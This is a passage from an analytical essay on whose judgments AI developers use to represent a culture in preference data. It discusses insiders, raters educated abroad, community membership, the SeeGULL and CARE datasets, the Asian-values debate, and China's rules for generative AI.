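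For each scenario, participants chose between following the custom and following the preference, both for what they would personally do and for what most people in that situation would consider appropriate. In one Brazilian scenario, a host offers coffee to a guest who would rather avoid caffeine late in the day. Only 20% of the Brazilian participants would have accepted the coffee out of respect for hospitality, but 80% said most people would consider accepting it appropriate.

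Borah and colleagues measured agreement as the share of participants who chose the more common option for a scenario, calculated within demographic groups.

| Setting of the scenario | Agreement | Would follow the custom themselves | Judged the custom appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own country | 80–81% | 66% | 69% |
| Nearby country | 89–91% | 75% | 78% |
| Distant country | 88–89% | 79% | 74% |

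Insiders may agree with each other less than outsiders do because they are aware of real disagreement that outsiders miss. Outsiders may also agree more because they know little and fall back on the same simple picture of a foreign place. Both explanations can be true. Borah and colleagues cite earlier research in which people perceived more variety within their own group than in others.

On the personal question, the disagreement among insiders is real, since they were reporting what they themselves would do. The outsiders' answers are harder to interpret. In distant countries, 79% would have followed the custom, although only 74% thought most people there would consider it appropriate. They may have been answering as cautious visitors.

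The study's instructions are some evidence that outsiders relied on a simple picture. Participants read that one option followed the local expectation and the other followed the actor's preference. Someone who knew nothing about Afghanistan could work out the expected answer from this description, while an Afghan might have grounds to dispute it. High agreement among outsiders is therefore weak evidence that they knew the custom.

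The measure could also have produced part of the gap, because it rises when fewer people judge a scenario. If a population is split 70 to 30, groups of five will show an average agreement of about 75%, and groups of three about 79%. Borah and colleagues report many percentages for single scenarios, such as 50%, 67% and 83%, that probably come from only a handful of people. A cleaner test would have equal numbers of insiders and outsiders judge the same scenarios, then compare both groups' answers with a large survey of the country.

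Whichever reading is right, the result counts against relying on one insider. What most people consider appropriate in a situation is a matter of fact, so if insiders split 80 to 20 on it, at least a fifth of them are wrong. It is also risky for a developer to treat agreement as a sign of quality, because keeping only the questions on which raters agreed would tend to favour the subjects they knew least about.

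### Who reaches the room

The insiders a developer can recruit are not typical of their community. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò describes a freelance journalist, Helen, who offered to give him a story because she had no idea what it was like to be Black. Táíwò is Black, but he is also a professor, and he had not grown up in the kind of poor neighbourhood she had in mind. He writes that if he had, they probably wouldn't have been on the phone together.

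Táíwò objects that the process that brings people into positions of influence also makes them unlike the people they are supposed to represent. US immigration law since 1965 has favoured skilled workers, which helped his parents enter the country and later helped him reach advanced classes and a university. He compares the roughly 112,000 Nigerian Americans who have advanced degrees to the 82 million Nigerians who live on less than a dollar a day. Deferring to whoever reaches a position of influence can therefore lead to "elite capture", in which a group's most advantaged members control its agenda and resources. Online rating work also excludes people without internet access, who by Táíwò's figure make up 44% of the world's population.

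The obvious reply is that excluding these insiders would be worse. If a developer turns away a Nigerian graduate as unrepresentative without recruiting, say, a Nigerian farmer instead, the decision passes to its own staff, who probably know less about Nigeria and have no standing there. Táíwò concedes much of this. He writes that deference is often an improvement on what came before, and that the person in the room may well know more than the others present. But he considers that a very low standard, and he thinks the rules deciding who gets into the room are the last thing anyone should accept as fixed.

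The reply is a good reason to include the graduate, but it doesn't justify treating her judgments as those of Nigerians in general, or publishing them under that description. Táíwò's example of a better approach is Flint, Michigan, where the city changed its water source in 2014. Within a month, residents reported discoloured, foul-smelling water. The state's environmental agency, which had fifty trained scientists, insisted that the water was safe. Residents then distributed sample kits to their neighbours and worked with outside scientists, whose laboratories showed that the agency's report was wrong. The residents noticed the problem, and the measurements established its extent. A developer can similarly ask the insiders she can reach what the questions have missed, then test what they say about the community against evidence from people she hasn't consulted.

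### Who counts as a member

All of this assumes that it is clear who belongs to a culture. Narayan denies that membership is a simple matter of fact, and asks whether she shares a culture with every other Indian woman. Most rating platforms ask people how they identify. This respects their sense of who they are, but their answers are hard to check, and anyone who wants the work has a reason to claim membership. The alternative is to require that other members recognise the person as one of them.

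The US Supreme Court case *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978) shows what can go wrong with recognition. A 1939 ordinance of the Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American community in New Mexico, gave membership to the children of men who married outsiders but not to the children of women who did. Julia Martinez, a member, had married a Navajo man. Their children grew up on the reservation, spoke the community's language, Tewa, and took part in its customs, but they could not vote in its elections or inherit their mother's home. A male member's child who had grown up far away and spoke no Tewa could be a member. The Court held that federal law did not allow Martinez to challenge the rule in federal court, which left the decision with the Pueblo.

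The Martinez children could give as good evidence of the community's values as recognised members with similar lives, and better evidence than a recognised member who had never lived there. Such evidence comes from experience, which neither self-identification nor an official list can replace. The children were also well placed, in the standpoint theorists' sense, to notice how the membership rule worked, because it disadvantaged them. Standing is a separate question, because a community has a strong claim to decide who takes part in its collective decisions, particularly after outsiders have long decided for it. Yet the children had an interest in how others represented the life they shared, and the rule that excluded them is the kind of boundary that Narayan expects powerful members to draw.

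Recognition also affects the argument from shared attitudes, because if a community's norms depend on its members' attitudes, who counts as a member can change what the norms are. Suppose that 1,000 recognised members vote on changing such a rule and 45% are in favour, while 90% of 200 excluded residents would favour the change. The change loses among recognised members, but 630 of the 1,200 people who live as part of the community, or 52.5%, support it. Counting attitudes cannot settle which total represents the culture, because the totals differ only in who is included.

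A developer should therefore ask raters separately how they identify, where in the community they have lived and for how long, and whether other members treat them as belonging. When these answers conflict, as they would have for the Martinez children, the developer can calculate the results with and without the disputed group and publish both.

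## Insiders who were educated or live abroad

People at home sometimes stop treating someone as one of them because she was educated abroad. If the woman from Lagos and Toronto criticises the way some Yoruba families treat widows, a relative may answer that she learned to think like that in Canada and no longer speaks as a Yoruba woman. A developer who hears this about a rater has to decide whether to discount her answers.

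### The charge of Westernisation

The relative assumes that the criticism came from abroad and that an idea from abroad can't really belong to the culture. In *Contesting Cultures*, Uma Narayan (1997) disputes both assumptions while defending feminists in poorer countries against opponents who call them Westernised and disloyal.

Narayan begins her reply with her own family. According to *Issues of Multicultural and Global Feminism through Uma Narayan's "Contesting Cultures"*, a teaching page from Oberlin College, she first understood oppression by watching how unhappy her mother was in the family's house. Her elders encouraged girls to study and to learn practical skills, but still expected them to defer to men. A daughter who took the encouragement seriously could come to reject that expectation without reading Western books.

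Narayan finds the same selective labelling in the use of the word "Westernisation". Critics apply it to feminism but not to television sets, which also arrived from elsewhere. The tradition they defend has usually changed too. Some customs that nationalists presented as ancient and national were recent and belonged to a small minority. The same tactic exists in the United States, where people who equate the nation's values with Christian ones call feminists un-American.

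Narayan's story about her mother is enough to refute the claim that such criticism must be foreign, but a single case can't show how many critics learned their views at home. For those who learned them abroad, the comparison with television matters more, since it suggests that something foreign can become part of a culture. But television became part of Indian life because millions of Indians bought sets, and an idea that only returning graduates hold has not spread in that way, even if it deserves to.

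As her reply shows, the woman from Lagos and Toronto has as much right as her relative to say how Yoruba families should treat widows. But a developer who wants to know how many Yoruba people agree with her needs other evidence.

### Partial insiders and connected critics

Anthropologists faced this problem before AI developers did, because many of them study their own communities. Lila Abu-Lughod (2012), in *Escribir contra la cultura*, the Spanish version of an essay first published in 1991, writes about "halfies", people whose national or cultural identity is mixed because of migration, parentage or education abroad. Colleagues worried that such researchers were too close to their subjects to be objective. Abu-Lughod answers that outsiders have a position too, as a French anthropologist did in Algeria during its war of independence. She does not claim that halfies are morally superior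 or have an advantage in doing anthropology. In her view, all ethnographers report truths as seen from a particular position.

Halfies face an unusual pressure because they answer to two audiences. They write for mostly Western colleagues, but educated members of the communities they describe also read their work and challenge it. A rater from Lagos who was educated abroad sends her ratings only to a company, and nobody in Lagos sees them or can object.

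Abu-Lughod borrowed the word "halfie" from Kirin Narayan. In *How Native Is a "Native" Anthropologist?* (1993), Narayan doubts that two halves are enough to describe anyone. She grew up in Bombay with an Indian father and a German-American mother. During her research in India, people presented her as a local man's granddaughter, a city woman or an American guest, depending on the occasion. Like Merton, she thinks that education, class or gender can sometimes matter more than cultural origin. She thinks the length of a relationship can too.

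Her example of someone "fully" Indian is the anthropologist M. N. Srinivas, who studied at Oxford in the 1940s and then went to live in a village in Mysore, the region where his family had settled generations earlier. The headman scolded him for shaving after his ritual bath instead of before it. Villagers liked him, but as a group they hid quarrels over sex and money from him. Some of this distance predated Oxford. Srinivas's father had left his village for the city so that his children could go to school, and Srinivas grew up there without absorbing the village's rules of purity, so an Indian who had never left the country might have made the same mistake about shaving.

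Close ties to a community can also hinder research. In *Insecurities of nativism*, Malvika Sharma describes fieldwork in a borderland among people who might be taken for her own community. Her local identity helped her past some barriers, but kinship and familiarity restricted her in other ways.

In *Interpretation and Social Criticism*, the philosopher Michael Walzer (1985) distinguishes critics by the standards they appeal to. One kind is a native who studied in Paris or Oxford, would have preferred to stay there, and returned to judge local arrangements by principles learned abroad. Walzer thinks this critic may be useful but prefers the "connected critic", who argues with his neighbours from principles they already hold. The connected critic may also have studied abroad, but he tries to tie any new ideas to the local culture. Walzer's examples include Gandhi and the Russian writer Alexander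 Herzen, who spent much of his life in exile.

On this account, foreign schooling alone doesn't determine whether someone can speak for their culture. Critics can usually appeal to a community's own ideals, because its rulers justify themselves by principles, such as equality, that they don't live up to. But people disagree about which principles are local. The relative in Lagos could call equality between husbands and wives a Canadian idea, while the woman could call it the respect her grandmother taught her.

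Walzer's distinction is hard to apply to preference data. Suppose two raters reject an answer that tells a widow to obey her husband's brothers. One rejects it because her family taught her that widows deserve particular respect, and the other because the advice would be unacceptable in Toronto. Their stored records are identical, so a developer can tell them apart only by asking for their reasons. Walzer's critic also earns authority by arguing with other members of the culture, which a rater working alone cannot do.

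### Who leaves, and what changes afterwards

None of this tells a developer how far such raters' values differ from those of people at home. The difference has several possible sources, and some of them can cancel out. Take the share of people who think a daughter may marry without her parents' consent. Let H₀ be that share among people at home when a group of students left, and H₁ the share at home now. Let A₀ be the share among the students just before they left, and A₁ their share now. Then

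A₁ − H₁ = (A₀ − H₀) + (A₁ − A₀) − (H₁ − H₀).

Today's gap in views between people abroad and people at home equals the gap before anyone left, plus the change among those abroad, minus the change at home. In an invented example, 55% of departing students and 40% of people at home once held a view, and the figures are now 65% and 50%. Both groups moved by 10 points, so the gap is still 15. A survey taken today would show only the 65% and the 50%, which would fit equally well if the students had left with views typical of people at home and changed abroad.

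Students who go abroad differ from those who stay even before they leave. Families who can pay foreign fees are richer and more urban than most, and students who choose a foreign university may already like what they know of the host country. To measure this difference, researchers need to question applicants before they leave, or compare students who narrowly won a scholarship abroad with students who narrowly missed one.

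AI researchers narrow the selection further when they recruit from the people around them. *CulturALL* (2026), a test of how well language models handle many languages and cultures, relied on 15 volunteers from universities and industrial research labs. Eleven were native speakers. The volunteers for Korean, Spanish, English and Japanese were Chinese nationals who had studied those languages for between eight and twenty years, and the one who covered Japanese had lived in Japan for a year. Long study may well be enough to write a correct Japanese sentence, but it gives a person much less experience of what Japanese families argue about.

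Changes in people's values after they move abroad are easiest to see when researchers question the same people before and after the move, along with a similar group who stayed. Most studies have weaker designs. *Muslim Integration into Western Cultures* (Norris and Inglehart, 2012), for example, used World Values Survey data to compare Muslim migrants in Western countries with the populations of 22 mainly Protestant or Catholic countries and of 20 countries where Muslims are the largest religious group. On average, the migrants' basic social values were roughly midway between those of the two groups of countries.

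Norris and Inglehart conclude that migrants gradually absorb much of the culture around them. That is plausible, but the surveys did not follow the same individuals over time, so some migrants may have been closer to Western views before they moved. For a developer, the cause matters less than the effect on the data. If 30% of people at home and 70% of people in the new country hold a view, a group of migrants midway between them would give an estimate of 50% for the home country, however many migrants took part.

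The age at which people move probably affects how much they change. Cheung, Chudek and Heine, in *Evidence for a Sensitive Period for Acculturation* (2011), surveyed people who had moved from Hong Kong to Vancouver. Those who had arrived young identified more strongly with Canada the longer they had lived there, but those who had arrived later did not. Identifying with a country is different from sharing its values, but the result is a reason to treat someone who grew up in Toronto differently from someone who moved there for a master's degree.

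Research on Chinese students suggests that both selection and experience matter, and that experience doesn't always push people towards the host country's values. In *Images of the World* (2010), Donglin Han and David Zweig compared people who had returned to China from Canada and Japan with middle-class Chinese people who had not studied abroad, and found that the returnees were more supportive of international cooperation. Students who already favoured cooperation may have been more likely to go abroad. Some of the people who changed most while abroad may never have returned, in which case studying returnees would underestimate the effect of living abroad.

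Fan, Pan and colleagues studied Chinese students in the United States in *How Discrimination Increases Chinese Overseas Students' Support for Authoritarian Rule* (2020). The students were more inclined towards liberal democracy than their peers in China. But in an experiment, encountering anti-Chinese discrimination made them more supportive of authoritarian rule and less convinced that China needed political reform. A developer therefore can't assume that studying in America simply makes a rater's views more American, or correct for it with a fixed adjustment for each year abroad.

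### Old memories and fresh comparisons

People who live abroad may also describe home as it was when they left. In the invented example, a student who reports what she remembers will say that 40% of people at home accept a daughter's free choice of husband, when 50% now do. She can make this mistake even if her own values have changed along with theirs. People who never left can also be slow to notice such changes, as Alessandra Voena observed about gender norms, so a fair test compares both groups. The developer could ask people at home and abroad to guess the results of a recent national survey, then check whether the errors grow with the time since each person last lived there.

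Years since departure is a crude measure of how well someone knows a culture now, because someone who calls her mother daily and goes home every summer keeps learning. Kirin Narayan similarly notes that foreign anthropologists who return to the same community year after year can correct their earlier mistakes, and that people let them into parts of life normally reserved for insiders. She quotes Paul Stoller, who worked for many years among the Songhay in Niger and found that going back forced him to confront errors from earlier visits.

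Living elsewhere can also improve what a person reports about home. People rarely mention a norm that everyone around them follows, and someone who has seen others do things differently is more likely to notice it. Formal study can also help by giving people terms for norms they already know. As a child visiting her father's town, Narayan knew that she must not touch the Brahman cook while he served food, and she saw that her girl cousins ate after the boys. She learned only later to call these things purity rules and gender hierarchy.

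The best evidence that unspoken norms are hard to find from inside comes from *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025), which collected questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. Native speakers said which questions they could answer without looking anything up, and a language model scored the answers on the pages that Google returned. Few people had written down the social norms that almost all the Chinese speakers knew. The speakers knew the answers to 96% of the questions on these norms, but the best page for each question scored only 2.7 out of 10 on average. For questions about language and proverbs, they knew 56% of the answers and the pages scored 6.5.

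For norms and everyday knowledge, searches in English often found better material than searches in the local language. One example was whether the start time on a Chinese cinema ticket is for the film or the trailers. Guo and colleagues suggest that local people take such knowledge for granted, while newcomers and foreigners have to ask.

Contrast with another culture draws attention to what is distinctive, which may not be what people at home care about most. A Japanese student in Atlanta may list taking off shoes and not tipping, but leave out looking after ageing parents because her American friends do that too. To check for this, a developer could have raters at home and abroad write separate lists of norms, then ask other people at home which norms are current and which matter.

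Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, asked people to write down the social norms they found in film plots from China, India, Iran and the United States. They recruited mainly through a platform whose workers live in English-speaking countries. Each writer must have lived in the relevant country for at least five of the past fifteen years, so someone who left ten years ago could still qualify. The researchers first showed each writer five images of things such as flags, festivals and historical sites to bring the home culture to mind.

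New raters, recruited in the same way and shown similar images, judged the human-written norms to be more specific to the culture than GPT-4's. This may reflect real knowledge, but flags and festivals also encourage people to think about what makes their country different, which could have influenced both the writing and the judging. Raters who had never left the country would have been a better check on the writers than raters who shared their circumstances.

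### Six raters and an insult

Jha, Davani and colleagues (2023), in *SeeGULL*, made one of the few direct comparisons between raters living in a region and raters living elsewhere who identify with it. To build a wide collection of stereotypes about nationalities for testing language models, they gave several models pairs of known stereotypes, had the models generate more, and chose the 1,000 most distinctive candidates for each of eight world regions. Three raters who lived in the region then judged each candidate. For seven of the regions, three more raters, who lived in North America but identified with a group from the region, provided a further set of annotations.

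The raters had to say whether they knew of the stereotype as a commonly held opinion, and were told explicitly that the question was not whether they agreed with it. Their answers therefore measure awareness of what people say about a group and don't show the raters' own values.

| Stereotype | Recognised by raters in the region (of 3) | Recognised by raters in North America (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
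| Indians smell bad | 0 | 3 |
| Nepalis are mountaineers | 0 | 2 |
| Colombians are poor | 1 | 3 |
| Italians are gangsters | 3 | 3 |
| Iranians are cruel | 2 | 0 |
| Japanese people are greedy | 2 | 0 |

An Indian family in New Jersey is more likely to have heard the insult about Indians than a family in Nagpur, because it is said by people who aren't Indian. Jha and colleagues expected some stereotypes to be familiar only to people living abroad, and gave a similar insult about the smell of curry as an example.

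Six raters are still very few. If where they live makes no difference and three of the six recognise a stereotype, there is a one in twenty chance that those three are the raters living abroad. If half of the people in each group know each stereotype, about 16 in every 1,000 stereotypes will split by chance as the insult about Indians did.

Jha and colleagues also counted a stereotype as present in a group if at least two of the group's three raters recognised it. By this rule, at least 10% of the stereotypes were present only among the raters abroad. Chance alone could produce a similar figure. If each stereotype were known to 80% of people in both groups, about 9% of the items would still count as known only abroad, and another 9% as known only in the region. The published examples suggest a real difference, but the overall percentage is weak evidence for one. With 100 raters in each group,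 a developer would usually detect a difference of 20 percentage points on a single item.

The comparison also mixes what raters know about their own countries with what they know about neighbouring ones. The 89 raters came from 16 countries, while the stereotypes concerned people from 178, so many raters must have been judging stereotypes about other countries in their region. The East Asian region, for instance, included South-East Asia. When two of three raters there recognised the stereotype that Japanese people are greedy, they may have been reporting what people elsewhere in Asia say about Japan. A cleaner test would compare Indians in India with Indians in North America.

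Jha and colleagues separately asked three raters in North America to judge how offensive each description would be if applied to a whole group, on a scale from −1 (not offensive) to 4 (extremely offensive). "Smell bad" averaged 2.6. The researchers recruited only in North America because the descriptions were in English, so the score doesn't measure how much the insult would hurt someone in India.

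### Nine raters in CARE

*SeeGULL* asked people what they had heard. Guo and colleagues went further by using the judgments of people with experience abroad to train models. Their dataset contains 3,490 questions and about 31,700 rated answers. The core raters were two Chinese, two Arabic and five Japanese native speakers. The Chinese and Arabic raters were university-level students, and the Japanese raters were working graduates who had lived abroad.

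Most of the questions came from existing collections. Because these contained little on social norms and everyday knowledge, Guo and colleagues had international students write 646 more. The students searched social media for phrases such as "culture shock" and "most surprised abroad" and turned what they found into questions. The researchers were deliberately using the contrast that comes from living in two places.

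The raters then scored nine models' answers to each question from 1 to 10 for how well they met native speakers' expectations. The Chinese part has more than 1,600 questions, so two people produced about 15,000 scores. For training, the researchers paired the highest-scoring answer to each question with the lowest-scoring one.

To check the scores, they gave 75 questions each to four more Chinese raters, one more Arab rater and four more Japanese raters. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It was 0.84 for Chinese, 0.86 for Arabic and 0.92 for Japanese. All three are high, though the Arabic figure depends on a single extra rater.

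Part of the reason is that the answers differed so much in quality. Suppose each score is the answer's quality, as the raters see it, plus an error of the rater's own. Alpha is then roughly

α ≈ V_quality / (V_quality + V_error),

where each V is a variance, the square of the typical spread. If quality has a spread of 2.5 points and the raters' errors a spread of 1 point, alpha is about 0.86. If the same raters compare answers whose quality has a spread of only 1 point, alpha falls to 0.5, although the raters have become no less careful. The nine models in *CARE* ranged from weak to very strong. On the Chinese test questions, an automatic judge gave Mistral-7B an average of 3.5 and GPT-4o an average of 8.7. Raters can agree that a garbled account of a festival is worse than a correct one while disagreeing about how to advise a daughter who wants to leave home.

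Agreement among similar people also can't reveal a preference they all share. Suppose that students abroad tend to favour answers that encourage independence, more strongly on some questions than on others. Their scores would rise and fall on the same answers, so the formula would count their shared preference as quality and alpha would go up. In the example with an alpha of 0.5, a shared preference with a spread of 1 point would raise alpha to 0.67, but a developer would still have to ask people at home to find out whether they agree.

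Guo and colleagues also left out very sensitive and controversial subjects, such as whether security concerns about the niqab are justified, because people's views on them diverge. They instead asked whether Chinese people like stinky tofu, and preferred answers reporting that some do and many don't. They say this choice helped produce the high agreement. It also removed many of the questions where foreign education would be most likely to matter.

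Training on the data improved the models. On 150 test questions per culture, Llama 3.1-8B's score in Chinese rose from 3.8 to 4.9 out of 10, a gain of 29%. Gemma2-9B's rose from 6.5 to 6.9 in Chinese, from 5.3 to 5.8 in Arabic and from 5.1 to 5.3 in Japanese. Models with little knowledge of a culture gained less, such as Mistral-7B, which rose only from 3.5 to 3.6 in Chinese.

The value of the cultural judgments is clearest in Chinese. When Guo and colleagues trained Gemma2-9B on a translation of UltraFeedback, a general-purpose preference dataset, the model's Chinese score fell slightly to 6.4. The same dataset raised its Arabic score from 5.33 to 5.77, while *CARE* raised it to 5.85. UltraFeedback therefore produced more than four-fifths of the Arabic improvement without any judgments from Arab raters about Arab culture.

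GPT-4o scored each answer by comparing it with a reference answer, which came from an existing collection or from the project's own annotators. A higher score therefore means that the model's answers moved closer to those references. Two tests of cultural knowledge that other teams built provide better evidence. Training improved scores on these tests for most cultures and models, though not on the Arabic part of one test. Raters with experience abroad evidently supplied useful knowledge about their cultures, but neither the training results nor the agreement figures can show whether they also supplied the values of people at home.

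### Which tasks suit such raters

The evidence best supports consulting insiders with experience abroad when a developer needs to find out what to ask about. They can point out customs that people at home wouldn't think to mention, as the students did for *CARE*. They are also well placed to notice where a chatbot's explanation would mislead a foreigner, since they have probably had to give such explanations themselves.

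Insiders who live abroad can also help identify insults that outsiders use. A safety team that relied only on the three raters in South Asia would have missed one that all three raters in North America recognised. But people abroad may miss an insult that one caste or region in India uses against another, so this doesn't make them better judges of offence in general.

Insiders educated abroad can be good raters on factual subjects they know, such as the meanings of proverbs or the order of events at a wedding. The native speakers in Guo and colleagues' study often didn't know the subject. The Arabic speakers could answer all the questions on social norms but only 20% of those on language and proverbs, and the Japanese speakers could answer 17% of those on subjects such as foods and places particular to their culture. On these subjects, a rater's hobbies or profession may matter more than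 where she lives.

The evidence does not support using raters who were educated or live abroad as the only representatives of what people at home value, especially on contested subjects like marriage, religion and obedience to parents. The migrants Norris and Inglehart studied differed from people in their countries of origin on this kind of question. If a developer asks raters abroad how many people at home hold a view, their answers may also rely on outdated memories. These raters' personal judgments are still good evidence about people like them, and millions of people living outside their country of birth use chatbots too. A Yoruba user in Toronto may want advice that takes into account how both her parents and her Canadian colleagues think. A rater with the same background represents her better than one who has never left Ibadan.

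Developers often record whether a rater lives abroad or whether she studied there, but not both, although the two can cause different problems. A nurse who had all her schooling in Lagos and moved to Toronto at 40 probably knows well how Lagos families lived when she left, but her knowledge may now be out of date. Someone who took a degree in Toronto and returned to Lagos ten years ago sees current life there every day, but he may come from a rich family and spend his time with other graduates. Visits and phone calls home would help the nurse keep up with changes, but they wouldn't make the graduate's background or social circle more typical.

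*SeeGULL* grouped raters by where they lived, so its results cannot show whether schooling made a difference. In *CARE*, the people who wrote the additional questions were both studying and living abroad, so the two influences cannot be separated. People can also receive a foreign education without leaving their own country. Kirin Narayan's father attended a school in India that gave him a strictly British education, and a form that recorded only the country of schooling would have listed him as educated in his own country.

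The woman from Lagos left at twelve, so she has both problems. If she moved back, she would soon learn what a wedding costs now and which customs her cousins have dropped. But she would still have spent her teenage years in Toronto, at the age when a new country has the most effect, judging by the evidence from Vancouver. Her answers about current customs would become more useful within a year or two, but her own values might stay partly Canadian for the rest of her life.

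## When experts, elders or governments speak for a culture

Any one rater sees only part of a culture, so a developer might turn to someone who claims to speak for all of it, such as the Nigerian government, a professor of Yoruba religion or a council of elders. Such people may know more than a rater does about what the community values, or they may have the authority to decide for it, but having one doesn't guarantee having the other. For example, a minister can sign a treaty on behalf of millions of people without knowing how they think widows should be treated.

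### Governments and "Asian values"

In spring 1993, ministers and representatives of Asian states met in Bangkok to prepare for a UN conference on human rights in Vienna. They claimed to speak for the whole continent, introducing the text they adopted, the World Conference on Human Rights' *Bangkok Declaration* (1993), as containing the aspirations of "the Asian region". It accepts that human rights are universal, but adds that states must consider them in light of regional particularities and different historical, cultural and religious backgrounds. It also opposes making aid conditional on human rights. The UN's *Bangkok NGO Declaration on Human Rights* (1993) records a separate statement from non-governmental organisations.

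The best-known advocate of "Asian values" was Lee Kuan Yew, prime minister of Singapore from 1959 to 1990. In a Tokyo speech, *Democracy and Human Rights for the World*, Lee (1992) argued that good government depends on a people's values and that Asians may not value what Americans or Europeans do. Speaking "as an Asian of Chinese cultural background", he listed what he wanted from a government: honesty, order, the rule of law, good schools, no racial or religious discrimination, and as much personal freedom as is compatible with the freedom of others. He said people in the Third World wanted the same things, though few of their elected governments provided them. He later said that African peoples consider it secondary whether a good government is elected.

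Lee knew his own values directly, but not those of Africans. His list also does little to distinguish Asians from anyone else, since most Europeans would accept nearly all of it. The disagreement appears when items on the list conflict. Lee credited Asian values with a Singaporean law that let police demand a urine test from anyone behaving suspiciously and required treatment for those who tested positive. He said American courts would strike it down as an invasion of privacy.

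Kim Dae-jung, a South Korean opposition politician who later became president, wrote one of the main replies to Lee. Lee had told the journal *Foreign Affairs* that governments in the East leave to families what families do best. In *Is Culture Destiny?*, Kim (1994) answered that Asian governments interfere in private life more than Western ones do. Korean households had to attend monthly neighbourhood meetings to receive government directives, and Singapore regulated chewing gum and spitting. Kim called Lee's account self-serving because it justified Lee's own rejection of Western-style democracy. He also argued that democratic ideas had Asian roots. The Chinese philosopher Mencius taught that people could overthrow a ruler who governed badly, almost two thousand years before John Locke made a similar argument in England.

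Kim also had a stake, and he chose historical examples that suited it. He praised China's Qin dynasty for treating everyone fairly under the law, although the dynasty is known in Chinese tradition for harsh punishments. He cited the old civil service examinations as proof of equal opportunity, though he noted that the candidates came from the aristocratic class.

In *Human Rights and Asian Values*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1997) denied that any set of values distinguishes Asians, who make up about 60% of humanity, from everyone else. He pointed out that nobody championed modern democracy in full before the Enlightenment, so a fair comparison of Asian and Western traditions has to look for its components, such as tolerance. He found such components in both traditions.

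Confucius, whom defenders of Asian values often cite, advised a follower to tell a prince the truth even if it offended him. He also thought a son should cover up for a father who had stolen a sheep, so loyalty to family can conflict with obedience to the state. In the 1590s, while the Inquisition was active in Europe, the Mughal emperor Akbar decreed that people could adopt whatever religion they pleased. Sen acknowledges that Akbar's tolerance had limits. Akbar also ordered that a young Hindu woman who left home for a Muslim lover be returned to her father by force.

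These examples refute the claim that freedom and tolerance are foreign to Asia. They can't show how many Asians held such values in 1993, because emperors and philosophers are even less representative than university students.

Lee and Sen both studied at Cambridge, so anyone who dismisses Sen as Westernised because of his foreign education would have to dismiss Lee too. Lee was there from 1946 to 1949, according to The Future of Asia's *Lee Kuan Yew* (2011). In interviews that Gardels published in *The Sage of Singapore*, Lee described himself as "a man of two cultures" and said that exposure to another culture doesn't change core values overnight. Sen says in *Beyond the Crisis* that his sense of Asian identity is very strong.

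### What Asian publics told the surveys

Lee, Kim and Sen all argued about the values of people who could have been asked about them. *Authority Orientations and Democratic Attitudes* (Dalton and Ong, 2004) used World Values Survey interviews from 1995 to 2002 to compare people in East and South-East Asia with people in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It covered six questions about authority, including whether people should always respect their parents, children should learn obedience and employees should follow instructions they disagree with.

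The Asian publics were slightly more deferential to parents. Across three questions about parents and children, the average gap between the two groups of countries was about six percentage points. In Singapore, 94% said that people should always love and respect their parents whatever their faults, compared with 78% in the United States, but only 73% said so in Japan. The regions differed even less on obedience, which 35% of Americans and an average of 36% in the Asian countries named as something children should learn.

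Dalton and Ong also counted the people who gave the deferential answer to at least four of the six questions. They made up 71% of Americans and 66% of Canadians, compared with 69% in Singapore, 86% in Vietnam, 36% in Taiwan and 35% in China. These totals probably understate deference in some Asian countries, because one of the six questions is whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing, and people who think their society already has too much will say no. Even so, the results give little support to the idea of a sharp divide between a deferential East and an individualist West.

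The difference between personal values and perceived norms may be part of the explanation. Dalton and Ong suggest that earlier scholars described the customs they saw people follow and assumed that people privately believed in them. Lee may have made the same mistake if he correctly described what Singaporeans expected of each other but misjudged how far their private values differed from those of Americans.

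Lee's case also depends on people who are more deferential at home being less supportive of democracy. This link was weak among Americans. The correlation between respect for parents and support for democracy was −0.10, so one accounts for about 1% of the variation in the other. In the Asian countries, the average relationship was close to zero.

Later evidence is more favourable to part of Lee's argument. *Asian vs. liberal democracy* (2023) separates "Asian" personal values, such as devotion to family, from "Asian" political values, such as wanting a paternal government that puts stability first. The personal values were compatible with support for liberal democracy, but countries with stronger political values showed less support for elections and political rights. The study compares national averages, so the pattern may not hold among individuals, and it can't show whether the values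 shaped the governments or the other way round. It also found wide differences within East and South-East Asia, which count against any single set of Asian values.

### What standing a government has

Lee argued from what Asians value to what rights they should have. Sen disputes the factual claim, but he also rejects the inference, because he thinks people have human rights as individuals, whatever their government or most of their neighbours prefer. Their dispute would therefore have remained even if surveys had fully supported Lee. A survey showing that 80% of a country would accept detention without trial would be good evidence of what those people accept, but it wouldn't give them the right to consent for those detained.

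Governments have standing to negotiate treaties and make laws, and elections strengthen that standing. Kim argues that policies meant to protect a people's way of life gain legitimacy only from public debate and consent. Where people risk punishment for disagreeing, officials hear less disagreement and may mistake silence for support, much as the men in Riyadh did with their neighbours.

The argument persisted after the 1990s. *Asian values remain the go-to defence of illiberalism* describes a recent revival of anti-liberal sentiment in China and parts of South-East Asia that puts economic development and community welfare above individual rights.

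China has also written official values into its rules for AI. Article 4 of its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, requires those who provide or use such services to uphold "core socialist values". The same clause prohibits content that incites subversion of state power, harms the country's image or promotes ethnic hatred, among other things. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not internal research. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 puts violations of core socialist values first among the risks developers must check for in training data and model answers.

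The Communist Party lists twelve core socialist values: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness. Kim could have endorsed most of these words, including "democracy", while meaning something very different by them. A developer therefore learns little from a list of value words until someone applies it to particular answers.

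In China, the government decides what standards raters must apply. Article 8 of the country's 2023 interim measures on generative AI requires developers who use human labelling to write clear labelling rules, train the labellers and check samples of their work. Suppose that 95% of raters working under such rules reject an answer that criticises an official policy. That figure would show that they followed the rules, and it would be the same whether 10% or 90% of them privately agreed with the criticism. A company offering a chatbot in China has to comply, but it should store these judgments separately and not publish them as evidence of what Chinese people value. The rules also give the Chinese government no authority over what a chatbot tells a Chinese-speaking family in Malaysia.

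### Scholars and specialists

Specialists usually claim to know about a culture without claiming the right to speak for it. A historian of Bengal may know more than almost any Bengali about how weddings there have changed, but no one has given her the authority to decide how they should be done.

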